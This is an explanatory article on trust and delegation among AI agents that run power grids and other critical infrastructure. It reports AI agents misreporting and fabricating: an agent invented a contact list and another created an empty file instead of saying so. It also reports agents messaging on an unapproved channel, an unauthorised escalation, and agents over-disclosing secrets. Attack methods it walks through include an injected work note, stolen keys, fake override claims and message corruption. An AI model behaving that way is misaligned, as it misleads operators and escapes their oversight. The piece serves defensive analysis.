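# Trust and delegation among AI agents that run critical infrastructure

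## Layers of control in infrastructure and the agents placed in them

Critical infrastructure is the equipment a society cannot do without for long, such as power grids, water works and large industrial plants. People run it through computers, and researchers and a few utilities have started to add AI agents to these systems, often in teams where one agent instructs, checks or acts for another. The main practical questions about trust and delegation among these agents are how the authority to act passes from a person through several pieces of software to a valve or a solar inverter, and how far each piece of software can safely rely on what the others report.

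### Operational technology and its levels

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and networks that measure and control physical equipment. It differs from the information technology of an office in that its outputs are movements, flows and voltages. Engineers commonly map it with the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the machinery up to the head office. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote with eight partner agencies, sets out the levels as follows:

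- Level 0, field devices: sensors, and actuators such as motors and valves, that touch the physical process.
- Level 1, local controllers: small dedicated computers that regulate one process or line automatically.
- Level 2, local supervision: the screens and supervisory systems through which staff watch and steer a single process.
- Level 3, site-wide supervision: systems that support operations across a whole site, including the "historians" that store past measurements.
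- Levels 4 and 5, enterprise and business networks: ordinary corporate computing.

Measurements generally travel up through these levels and commands travel down. The agencies place language models mostly in the top levels, 4 and 5, and simpler predictive models below.

A mistake in the lower layers is harder to undo than one in the upper layers. If someone corrupts a business database, the company can usually restore last night's copy, but no backup can reverse the physical effects of OT. The agencies' examples of what OT controls are the delivery of chemical or biological agents, dams, wastewater treatment and road traffic. Cancelling a command does not remove untreated wastewater already discharged into a river, or repair equipment burnt out by an overvoltage. Speed adds to the risk. CISA and its partners warn that where AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators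 become aware of them.

### Agents, chains and two kinds of trust

An agent here is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking actions through tools. The model is usually a large language model, which reads and writes text. The tools are other programs the model can call, such as a solver that computes how power will flow through a network or an interface that sends commands to a device. The survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz et al., 2026) reduces most designs to one loop, in which the agent observes its surroundings, reasons about what to do, acts, updates its memory, and begins again.

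When several agents work together, their loops interlock because one agent's action becomes another's observation. Designers usually give each agent a role and a limited set of tools, which keeps tasks small and makes faults easier to find, but also lets a small error spread from one agent to the next. Many designs therefore include a supervising agent, which instructs, checks or can overrule others. This helps, but as Al-Refai and colleagues point out, it also shifts trust to the supervisor. The operator then has to rely on whatever approves the planner's work instead of on the planner.

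A delegation chain is the sequence of handovers from a person, through one or more agents, to the agent that finally acts. Each handover calls for two separate judgements. Authorisation trust is accepting that another agent is entitled to ask for an action, and information trust is accepting that what another agent reports is true. For example, when a caller orders a breaker closed and says the repair crew has left the line, a control-room engineer must judge both whether the caller has the right to give that order and whether the crew has really left.

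The distinction follows *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studies networks of agents with different owners. In that paper, authorisation and delegation trust concerns whether agents stay within the permissions that users or upstream agents gave them, and whether those permissions still hold after several handovers. Information and provenance trust concerns whether anyone can trace and verify messages, tool outputs and intermediate evidence. The paper also lists trust in an agent's identity and capabilities, in group decisions, and in the settling of accounts afterwards, but the first two kinds matter most in a control room. They are easy to confuse in practice because one agent's output can serve the next agent as an instruction, as evidence, or as both.

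### What researchers and utilities have built

*Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which five agents work together to repair three kinds of problem in a power network: voltages outside their permitted range, overloaded lines, and sections cut off from supply. The system is a good example because its parts are clearly separated.

The topology agent reads the network data and lists the violations. The planner, which contains the language model, writes a multi-step plan as a machine-readable list of tool calls. It is instructed to prefer rerouting power with switches, then using batteries, and only then cutting customers' load. The executor turns the list into commands to a power-flow solver, which runs them on a sandboxed copy of the network. The validator then recomputes the copy's state and approves the plan if the violations are gone and no new ones have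 appeared. Otherwise, it restores the copy to its earlier state and sends the problem back to the planner. Finally, a summariser explains the solution in plain language and stores the case as training material.

Zhang and colleagues tried six language models from OpenAI and Google as planners on standard test networks. The largest network had 69 buses, the nodes where lines and loads meet. Four models resolved every scenario, while the two smallest resolved 63% and 44%. The fastest model took under six seconds on average, and the larger ones took more than sixteen.

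These results are encouraging as a test of an idea, and the paper mostly presents them that way, calling the system an exploration and not a production-ready product. Its conclusion goes further, claiming that the sandbox and rollback make the framework suitable for critical infrastructure. The tests do not support that claim. Rollback works perfectly on a simulated copy of the network because the copy has no physical transformers that could overheat before a change is reversed. The planner is also permitted to add a battery at a chosen bus, which is instant in a simulator but takes longer on a real network. The experiments did not need to address whether an agent was entitled to act, since all five agents belong to one program with one owner. The validator can overrule the planner if a plan does not work, but it does not check whether the planner was entitled to change that part of the network.

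The wider field looks similar. In the systems surveyed by Al-Refai and colleagues, trusted engineering software usually does the calculations, while the language model interprets requests, picks tools and explains results. Of the fourteen power-system works they compare, only Grid-Agent gets their top mark for safety, because of its planning, validation and rollback. They count security among the least mature aspects of the group. They read the evidence as supporting feasibility but not "deployment-grade robustness", because the tests leave out most of what goes wrong in service, such as corrupted measurements, outdated network maps, failed tools and hostile instructions. Most of the systems listed in a tutorial of the same year, *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), are also tied to simulators or solvers.

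Utilities have begun to use some of this work, chiefly for studies. To find out whether the grid can accept a new solar plant or survive the loss of a line, engineers run a long series of simulations, and agents can do much of the preparation. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, engineers at the US utility Duke Energy use agents from Amazon Web Services for this, and Amazon says the agents cut about two weeks of manual data preparation to hours. The engineers direct the studies and make all final decisions, so a bad output wastes time and perhaps money but can't affect equipment unless a person acts on it.

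The French transmission operator RTE is at an earlier stage of the same process. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose a planning agent that breaks a study into steps and hands them to executor agents. A human expert would validate the plan at the start and at each new round of actions. They have built a first interface between agents and RTE's simulation software, and preliminary tests included grids of realistic size. Their design already specifies that staff who operate the grid should not be able to use an agent to reach the tools that planners use to alter its structure. They list several problems to solve before operational deployment, and they want agents to assist experts, not replace them.

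AI tools that advise operators in real time are mostly still being tested. GAIA, a language model for grid dispatch discussed by Al-Refai and colleagues, makes recommendations and leaves the decision to human dispatchers. In rare events, even its correct recommendations could come late or with too little urgency. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, plans to try AI tools from Amazon in its own test control centre to support human oversight, according to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*. In July 2026 the US Department of Energy announced 278 publicly funded AI research projects. Among them, POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* highlights the Electric Power Research Institute's "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine" for local distribution networks. The department has also released a testbed for agents in operational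 technology (OT) environments, according to Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*.

None of these projects lets a team of language-model agents control live equipment. Private deployments may go further, but almost all the published experiments relevant to trust between agents were run in simulation, and most involve electricity.

### A chain of four links

The following example takes its physical setting from Xia's simulated network, a feeder (the local circuit that carries power to streets and businesses) with 26 solar systems totaling 8.13 megawatts of capacity. When the sun is strong and local demand is low, solar output pushes the voltage up. The operator therefore caps how much each plant may export, to keep voltage everywhere between 0.95 and 1.05 times its nominal value. Later the operator may want to relax some caps, because curtailed solar power is wasted.

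In a hypothetical delegation chain, a human operator instructs a planning agent, which instructs a feeder agent that looks after this one circuit. The feeder agent instructs a fleet agent, which sets the export limits of the solar plants. The fleet agent may well belong to another company, such as an aggregator that manages many small plants for their owners.

| Link | Order passed down | Who may order what? | Whose report comes back? |
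|---|---|---|---|
| Operator to planning agent | Release as much solar power on this feeder as the voltage limits allow, until 15:00 | Does the operator's authority cover this feeder, and how much of it may pass to software? | The planning agent's summary of what happened |
| Planning agent to feeder agent | Raise exports in one zone by 400 kilowatts | Does this request fall within what the operator asked for? | The feeder agent's estimate of voltages along the circuit |
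| Feeder agent to fleet agent | New export limits for four named plants | May this agent set limits for plants that other people own? | The fleet agent's account of what each plant is producing |
| Fleet agent to solar plants | A set-point for each inverter | Does the inverter accept commands from this account? | Readings from the plants, relayed through the manufacturer's cloud service |

The operator's original wording is lost by the third link in the chain. The fleet agent receives only the feeder agent's request, unless the chain is designed to carry proof of where the request began and what limits came with it. Reports also lose information on the way up. Three agents and a manufacturer's cloud sit between the roof and the control room, so the operator reads a summary of an estimate of some readings.

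Either kind of trust can fail on its own. Suppose the planning agent misreads a maintenance note and orders a release on the neighbouring feeder as well. Every measurement in the chain is accurate, but nobody with the authority to request that release did so.

Or suppose the orders are valid but the readings from the solar plants are false. The highest voltage on the feeder is 1.044, but the feeder agent estimates 1.030. The release will add 0.015, so the agent predicts 1.045. That is inside the limit, so it goes ahead, and the true voltage rises to 1.059, which is over the limit. This weakness is plausible. Xia cites a 2025 disclosure of 46 vulnerabilities in the inverters and cloud platforms of three major manufacturers that could let an attacker take over whole fleets.

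Engineers and researchers disagree about where to place trust in such a chain. Some would trust supervising agents to watch, rate and overrule the agents that act. Others would rely on permissions that narrow at every handover, so that the fleet agent never has more authority than its current task requires. A third group would rely on a gate, a fixed check outside the agents that tests each action against the physics of the network before the action reaches the equipment. A fourth would trust people and keep language-model agents out of safety decisions.

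## How delegated authority goes wrong

Those four positions address different failures. Some of these failures require an attacker, while others can happen when every person and agent in the chain is honest. The solar feeder examples are all hypothetical, and they make the failures easier to compare because they share one chain, which runs from the operator through the planning, feeder and fleet agents to the solar plants.

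### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is an agent that holds a permission and uses it for someone who lacks that permission. The term goes back to N. Hardy's 1988 paper *The confused deputy*, which is still cited in recent work on agents, such as *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026).

Suppose the utility also runs a maintenance agent, which reads contractors' work notes and may not change export limits.

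1. An intruder gets into a contractor's account and adds a line to a work note, asking for the export caps in the eastern zone to come off before the crew arrives.
2. The maintenance agent summarises the note and passes the request to the feeder agent along with the rest of the job.
3. The feeder agent has the right to change the caps, and it treats a message from another of the utility's agents as sanctioned.
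4. The fleet agent receives a valid order from the feeder agent and raises the limits.

Authorisation trust failed at the third step. The feeder agent identified the maintenance agent but did not check whether it was entitled to make this request. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes the same pattern, in which one agent retrieves untrusted content, summarises it and forwards it to a more privileged agent. The summary hides the origin of the request, because the intruder's line reaches the feeder agent in the maintenance agent's words. According to Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, language models are especially exposed because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever prompts them, which in a chain is the previous agent.

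The failure is also hard to spot afterwards, because every login was genuine. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, warns that audit logs in such cases look legitimate, which delays detection. An attacker is usually behind the failure, but a contractor who sincerely thought the caps should be removed could have written the same line.

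Defining the failure exactly is harder than it looks. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) proposes that a confused deputy exists when an agent has permission for the target but the user who started the task does not. In its example, an employee asks an agent to list everyone's salaries. The agent should refuse because the employee isn't allowed to read the personnel database, even though the agent is. Read literally, this rule would also forbid ordinary delegation. The grid operator uses the fleet agent precisely because the agent has a login on the inverters and the operator does not.

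A better test, from *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026), is whether the requester was entitled to *cause* the action. Someone who pays through a payment gateway has no direct authority over the banking system, but is entitled to cause the payment. By this test, the operator's release is legitimate and the maintenance agent's request is not. Applying the test requires recording what each requester may cause, as well as what each account may do.

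### A false superior

The fleet agent belongs to another company and recognises the feeder agent only by its digital key. If that key is stored in a configuration file that several agents share, someone could copy the file and send the fleet agent new limits from another computer, and the key would pass the fleet agent's check. Making the real feeder agent more careful would not help, because it takes no part in this.

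The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say attackers can steal keys that never change, that several agents share or that organisations protect poorly. They add that detection tools may miss the impostor, because engineers tune those tools to recognise normal behaviour and the commands come from a trusted identity. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats the replay of a stolen credential as a separate threat from the confused deputy. The first calls for better proof of identity, and the second for a check on what a correctly identified agent may request.

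An attacker can also fake authority without a key, by writing in a message that the shift manager has approved the change and that the feeder agent may skip the voltage study. Conventional control software would ignore this claim because it has no field for it, but a language model reads it along with everything else. In tests of older models reported in *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026), claims such as "CEO override" cut compliance with rules by nearly 49% on average.

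Both versions are failures of authorisation trust that depend on an impostor. Agents can also defer to text that was not written to deceive them. *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) reports an incident in a working multi-agent system in which an unauthorised escalation followed exposure to routine content, with no attacker involved. One incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it does mean keeping impostors out would not be enough to prevent it.

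### Permissions that widen at a handover

The operator authorised a release on one feeder until 15:00, and the planning agent turned that into a 400-kilowatt release in one zone. Suppose the feeder agent then sends the fleet agent the four new set-points along with its general credential for the feeder, which covers all 26 solar systems and has no end time. A bug in the fleet agent causes it to apply the new limits to all 26 systems. The feeder agent has given the fleet agent control of 8.13 megawatts of capacity to make a 0.4-megawatt change, about twenty times what the task needed.

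Authorisation trust failed without any deception or break-in, because the fleet agent's credential allowed it to set limits but did not specify for which plants, for how long or on whose behalf. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem and explains how it builds up. The first agent summarises the user's task, the next receives only part of the description, and the last calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The resulting command is authenticated, but nothing connects it to what the user authorised.

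*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a simpler case from office software, in which an agent assigned to analyse one document tries to write to the user's mailbox. It could do so only if the handover had given it more access than the job required. Organisations let this happen largely for convenience. In one scenario in the Australian guidance, a company gives a procurement agent broad access "to reduce friction" and reviews its permissions only once, at the start. Agents can also keep permissions for too long, either because the permissions outlast the task or because sub-agents keep running after their supervisor has stopped.

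Excess permission may do no harm for months, but it mainly makes other failures larger. An intruder who takes over a fleet agent with a general credential could disturb the whole feeder, instead of only the four plants the agent could reach with a limited one.

### Authority laundering

In authority laundering, every step is within its permissions and the result is still not what the operator wanted.

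On the feeder, this could start when the operator, wanting to waste less solar power, asks for as much to be released as the voltage limits allow. The planning agent picks a zone at the far end of the line and requests 400 kilowatts more from it. The feeder agent finds that this would push the voltage too high. It is allowed to lower caps anywhere to protect the voltage, so it cuts exports closer to the substation by 600 kilowatts. The cut is larger than the gain because power fed in at the far end generally raises the voltage more, so each kilowatt added there can require cutting more than one elsewhere. The fleet agent applies both changes, and total exports fall by 200 kilowatts. The planning agent then reports, truthfully, that exports in the zone are up by 400 kilowatts and all voltages are within limits.

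The feeder as a whole now delivers 200 kilowatts less, although the operator asked for an increase. No agent exceeded its authority, and no report was false. Each agent was right to accept the request it received, but authorisation trust failed across the chain because no agent was responsible for comparing the combined result with the original instruction.

This makes authority laundering difficult to catch by checking permissions alone. *Proof-of-Continuity* defines a safety property that requires every privilege used along a chain to have been granted at the chain's start, and this chain satisfies it. The chain would also pass a voltage check. Comparing total solar output before and after would catch the problem, but only if someone had specified that total output was the goal.

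The word "laundering" suggests intent, and someone who knew the permissions well could construct such a sequence on purpose, but it can also arise without an attacker. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) explain how, using the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that for current AI models this zone covers roughly everything that does not trigger a safety filter or break a system instruction. In a longer chain, a small mismatch of intent can pass through more agents before one of them questions it.

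### The authority gradient

An agent may also carry out an order it has good reason to object to. Tomašev and colleagues relate this to the authority gradient, a term they trace to a 1992 aviation paper by Alkov and colleagues. An authority gradient is a gap in rank, experience or ability wide enough to impede communication and cause errors. A senior person may overestimate what a junior one knows and give too little detail, and the junior person may notice a problem and keep quiet.

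Suppose the feeder agent relies on its own voltage estimate and orders the fleet agent to raise exports from four plants. The fleet agent has a fresh reading showing that the voltage at one plant is already close to the limit, but the feeder agent hasn't asked for readings. The fleet agent complies, and the voltage exceeds the limit.

The feeder agent was entitled to give the order, so authorisation trust was sound. Information trust failed because the fleet agent treated the order as evidence that it was safe to carry out. This failure can happen without an attacker. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that language models' tendency to agree with whoever is speaking to them, and their bias towards following instructions, could make an agent reluctant to question such an order.

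There is some experimental evidence that agents defer to those of higher status. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), researchers gave two agents different status and had one ask the other for something a model should refuse, using a standard collection of unsafe prompts, some as mild as a request for a dirty joke. Agents complied more often when they had the lower status. Another language model judged the answers, and human annotators agreed with it in about 80% of the cases they checked. The experiment did not test whether low-status agents would withhold a measurement that contradicts a superior, which is what matters in a control room.

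### Two authorities at Überlingen

Aviation also has a thoroughly documented case in which two legitimate authorities gave opposite orders and a subordinate's objection went unheeded. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo plane flying from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen, Germany, killing all 71 people aboard the two planes. The official account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German air accident investigation bureau.

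The two aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet, under the control of a single air traffic controller in Zurich. Both carried TCAS, an automatic system that locates nearby aircraft by their transponder signals. When a collision threatens, it issues a matched pair of instructions, so that one crew climbs and the other descends. The BFU report and the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, an account by the US aviation regulator, give this sequence:

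- 43 seconds before the collision, the controller ordered the Tupolev to descend.
- About 35 seconds before, TCAS instructed the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain complied.
- The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was indicating a climb. The commander replied, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller, and the descent continued.
- 29 seconds before, the controller repeated his order. He then gave the crew the wrong direction for the other aircraft.
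- 13 seconds before, the Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent by radio. The controller was dealing with a third aircraft and did not hear them.
- 5 seconds before, the copilot again remarked that TCAS was indicating a climb.

BFU named two immediate causes: the controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS instruction. An underlying problem was that the rules did not settle whether the controller or TCAS took priority. TCAS instructions are designed to override the controller's, but the investigators found the regulations and manuals "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The Tupolev's manual described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions, but elsewhere prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS. According to FAA, the investigators considered the guidance from the Boeing's operator clear. BFU also blamed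 the Zurich service's management, which had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested.

The first lesson for AI agents is that authorities must be ranked before they conflict, and everyone must use the same ranking. TCAS works only if both crews obey it, and when one crew obeyed and the other did not, both aircraft descended. Suppose two companies run fleet agents on the same feeder, and a local voltage alarm calls for lower exports while the feeder agent calls for higher ones. If one company ranks the alarm first and the other ranks the feeder agent first, one fleet will cut exports while the other raises them, even though each is following its own rules correctly.

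Second, the controller did not know that TCAS had contradicted his order, so he repeated it. BFU recommended that aircraft transmit TCAS instructions to controllers automatically. A planning agent would need the same kind of notice when a local device overrides its order, or it may keep reissuing that order.

Other features of the accident do not carry over to AI agents. TCAS follows a fixed procedure and uses its own measurements, independently of equipment on the ground. The accident therefore supports giving a narrow, independent safety device priority in an emergency, but it is little evidence about whether to obey an AI model that has reasoned its way to a conclusion. The crew's behaviour may not carry over either. BFU assumed they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first and settled an uncertain situation for them. Separate experiments would be needed to show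 whether language-model agents also commit to the first order they receive. Both authorities were genuine, so the case is no guide to handling impostors.

*Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, published on a pilot's own website, Code7700, reports that the BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, recommended requiring pilots to follow TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, whatever the controller orders. It reports that the International Civil Aviation Organization now agrees.

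### Errors that later agents accept as fact

Information trust can also fail without any pressure from above. One evening the manufacturer's cloud service returns no reading for one of the four plants. The fleet agent fills the gap with a typical value for that hour and does not mark it as an estimate. The feeder agent stores the number with the day's measurements. The planning agent then reports that all four plants responded as expected, and the next morning's plan relies on that summary. After two handovers, nobody further up can tell that one of the four readings was an estimate.

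Reid and colleagues call this a cascading reliability failure. They cite a study by Barrak of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors, even though the critic's purpose was to notice them. This is discouraging for any design that relies on later agents to catch mistakes.

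A real example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a fitting name instead of reporting that there was no list. Agents that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. They searched for four days, each spending more than eight hours, while people repeatedly told them the list did not exist.

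The example undermines two obvious defences. The team already mixed models from different developers, which is supposed to prevent shared mistakes. Monitoring the messages between agents would have missed part of the problem, because the file spread the error to agents that had received no message about it. Agents may also communicate outside the channels that people monitor. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had exchanged messages on a channel nobody had approved.

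The result in the AI Village was wasted time. The Australian guidance is written partly for operators of critical infrastructure, but it illustrates its risks with invented scenarios. Neither source documents physical harm caused by one AI agent delegating to another, though such cases may exist.

### How losses add up along a chain

A simple calculation shows why the length of a chain matters. Take one safety condition, such as "stop at 15:00", and suppose each handover preserves it with probability 0.98. This figure is an illustration and not a measurement. The probability that the condition survives five handovers is

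0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90.

A chain can fail about one time in ten even when each step works 49 times out of 50. The four-link chain in the feeder example would do slightly better, succeeding about 92% of the time.

The multiplication assumes that a lost condition stays lost, which is a reasonable approximation given Barrak's result. It also assumes that the chance of losing the condition at one handover does not depend on what happened at the others, which is much harder to defend.

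Delegated authority can go wrong because each agent works from the previous agent's version of the instruction. If every summary is a little vaguer than the last, later agents have less to go on. If the probability that a condition in the instruction survives a handover falls by two points each time, from 0.98 at the first to 0.90 at the fifth, the condition would survive all five only 73% of the time.

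The same circumstances can also make every handover harder at once. Suppose that in a chain of five handovers, the agents always preserve the condition on nine days out of ten. On the tenth, during a storm with unusual orders and missing data, each handover preserves it with probability only 0.80. The average per handover is still 0.98. Over all days, the chain preserves the condition about 93% of the time, compared with about 90% if every handover had the same 0.98 probability every day. But on the storm day, when the operator most needs the condition, the chain preserves it only about a third of the time.

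A second agent's check is also less useful when both agents share the same weaknesses. Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. An operator who has one agent check another by comparing their answers would therefore get no warning in most cases where both were wrong.

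## The case for agents that supervise and rate one another

There is still a serious argument for having agents check one another. Authority laundering, for example, can get past both permission checks and voltage checks. To catch it, someone has to compare the original request with the combined plan and notice that the plan defeats the request. A person can do this for a few orders a day, but when agents issue orders every few seconds, only another agent can read each plan and object before the equipment responds if the plan makes no sense.

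The other half of the argument is that trust in an agent should depend on how it behaves. The fleet agent's credential stays valid even after a bad software update. A trust score is a number that a controller or another agent keeps about an agent and revises after each action. The score can fall as soon as the agent starts failing checks, and the agent's authority can fall with it. Supporters of this view would have a supervising agent, a safety advisor, or a panel of different models judge each plan from the feeder and fleet agents, and let a running score decide how much those agents may do.

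### Teams with one faulty member

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced faults into one agent at a time in six existing multi-agent systems. Some systems were linear, with each agent passing its work to the next. Others were flat, with agents communicating as equals, or hierarchical, with a higher-level agent, such as a judge, hearing from several others and deciding. The systems wrote short programs, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and compared chatbot answers, so no task involved physical equipment. To create the faults, the researchers used AutoTransform, which rewrites an agent's instructions so that it makes errors that are hard to notice, and AutoInject, which alters an agent's messages after it has written them.

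Average performance fell by 5.5% in the hierarchical teams, 10.5% in the flat ones and 23.7% in the linear ones. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for the hierarchical teams (12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact figures. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical teams' smaller drop to the higher-level agent, which always sees several answers to the same question. The solar feeder chain is linear, and no agent in it produces a second answer. A supervisor at the top would probably bring the same benefit only if it also received a second, separately prepared plan or voltage estimate.

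It also matters which agent is faulty. In the hierarchical teams, the researchers made a debater or a solver faulty, but never the judge. In two of the other systems, they also tested faults in the agent that hands out the work, and scores were lower than when the agent doing the work was faulty. One programming team scored 26.8 with a faulty coder and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. The other scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 when the agent instructing it was faulty.

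The researchers repaired most of the damage in the weaker structures by telling every agent to challenge what it received and adding an inspector that reads and corrects every message. A programming team with a linear structure normally solved 76.2% of its problems, but only 43.3% after AutoTransform had corrupted its coder. With both additions it solved 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. That recovery is far better than in Barrak's result, where later agents corrected few earlier errors despite having a critic. One possible reason is that a short program contains nearly everything a checker needs to judge it, whereas a plan for a feeder depends on measurements the checker must take on trust.

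Some of the study's smaller findings are less encouraging. Most teams handled syntax errors better than code that was well formed but wrong, such as a loop that starts at 1 instead of 0. A comment saying that the bug had already been fixed could also mislead agents in all six systems into accepting faulty code. In a control room, the equivalent would be a note on a plan saying that the voltage study is complete. The study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old, so current models may do better on both counts.

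Later work supports the ranking only in part. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used the same two methods on trees with parent and child agents, on chains, and on fully connected teams, in which every agent talks to every other. Averaged over the paper's four tasks, AutoTransform raised the error rate of undefended teams by about 18 percentage points in trees, 27 in chains and 26 in fully connected teams. With AutoInject the figures were about 20, 22 and 27, so the tree had little advantage over the chain. The trees also had six agents while the other teams had four, which may have diluted the fault in the trees.

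### A coordinator in a simulated factory

*Hierarchical Adversarially-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (Alqithami, 2025) tested supervision in a setting closer to a plant, a simulated factory with eight controllers and 64 sensors. A local agent defended each controller and could raise an alert, quarantine its part of the factory or install a patch. A coordinator received summaries from all eight and could isolate a section of the network, patch the whole factory or restart machines. These agents were small neural networks that learned by trial and error, not language models. An attacker learned alongside them how to scan the network, spread through it, block traffic and tamper with data.

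According to the abstract, the design substantially outperforms teams without a coordinator, but the detailed results do not support this. Teams with and without a coordinator both had F1 scores of about 0.80 (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1) and false-alarm rates of about 7%. Both clearly outperformed a system of fixed rules, which had F1 scores of 0.44 to 0.53 and a false-alarm rate of about 50%, although the fixed rules detected attacks roughly five times sooner. With 24 defenders, adding the coordinator made training take about seven times as long.

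The attacker in this experiment acted only on the subsystems, and Alqithami reports no test with a compromised coordinator. This gap is serious because the coordinator can restart machines across the factory, and Huang and colleagues found that faults did more damage in the agents directing the work than in those doing it.

### Rating messages by a model's attention

A supervisor that only objects leaves the faulty agent in place to try again. With a trust score, an agent starts with a default level of trust, a test grades each of its messages or actions, and the agent is penalized once it has failed often enough. Designs differ in what they test and how they penalize the agent.

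He and colleagues take their test from inside a language model. When such a model predicts the next word, it weighs the words that came before, and it does this through many parallel components known as attention heads. The researchers found that the weights shift in recognisable ways when a message is untrustworthy. Their system works as follows:

1. A monitoring model, the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, reads each message together with the task and the earlier conversation.
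2. For each of 32 attention heads, the system calculates how much weight the message receives, averaged over the model's layers.
3. Six small statistical models turn these 32 numbers into six probabilities: that the message is false, illogical, irrelevant, biased, unclear or badly written.
4. If any one of the six exceeds its threshold, the system blocks the message. When the factual score is borderline, another model checks the claim with a web search.
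5. If the system has flagged more than 80% of an agent's messages over the last 20 queries, it removes the agent from the team.

The agent therefore has individual messages discarded first and is then removed. The tested policy has no stage in between where an agent may still report measurements but no longer give orders.

The tests used physics questions, general-knowledge questions, mathematics problems and short programming tasks, and again involved no physical system. By default, one agent was compromised. The filter caught 77% to 90% of malicious messages and wrongly flagged 7% to 10% of messages when there was no attack. It did about as well when the small monitoring model watched a team built on the stronger GPT-4o.

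How much this helped depended on the attack. In one attack, an intruder intercepts messages to make the team refuse its task. Against a fully connected team answering physics questions, the attack succeeded 94.6% of the time without a defence, 23.5% with the message filter and 1.4% when the system could also remove agents. With three of the four agents compromised, the filter alone held the success rate to 28.4%. AutoInject was harder to stop. In the same setting, the filter cut the team's error rate from 74.5% to 49.1%, compared with 39.6% for an undefended team that was not attacked. The removal rule caught every malicious agent and no honest ones.

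He and colleagues also tried asking GPT-4o to rate each message, which was slower and less accurate than a statistical measurement of another model's attention. GPT-4o took nearly 12 seconds a message instead of 0.4, and it never caught more than 68% of the malicious ones. This is awkward for the view that agents should supervise agents, because the appeal of a supervising agent is that it can read a plan and object in time.

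The filter is weakest at judging factual accuracy, which matters most for a plant. At the best single threshold, the factual score flagged 33% of sound messages, which is why the design falls back on a web search. But a web search can't find the voltage on a particular feeder this afternoon. A report of 1.030 when the true value is 1.044 is clear, relevant, logical and well written, so the other five scores would probably let it through. The removal rule is also lenient. If the filter catches 85% of false messages and wrongly flags 8% of sound ones, an agent that lies in half its messages will have about 47% of all its messages flagged and will not be removed.

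### The trust-vulnerability paradox

Trust between agents may create risks even when none of them is faulty. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trust-vulnerability paradox", in which raising trust between agents makes them better at their shared task but also more likely to reveal or permit too much.

The researchers ran 1,488 exchanges between pairs of agents in 19 invented scenes, set in a company, a deep-sea archaeology project and a Mars colony. One agent held sensitive information, such as a warehouse password, and the other needed its help. The researchers set the level of trust through instructions, such as telling the first agent that it trusted its colleague very much or not at all, and labelled three levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. They counted how often the first agent disclosed more than the task required.

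| Model | Over-disclosure at trust 0.1 | At trust 0.5 | At trust 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 5% | 22% | 71% |

Urgent or out-of-scope requests led to over-disclosure in 41% of cases, compared with 20% for impersonation attempts, which the agents recognised more easily. This matters for control rooms, where urgent requests are common. Xu and colleagues also tested a guardian agent that reviews each answer before it goes out. At the highest trust level, it cut over-disclosure from 71% to 36% for Llama and from 50% to 40% for DeepSeek. This is evidence for supervision, though over-disclosure remained common even with the guardian.

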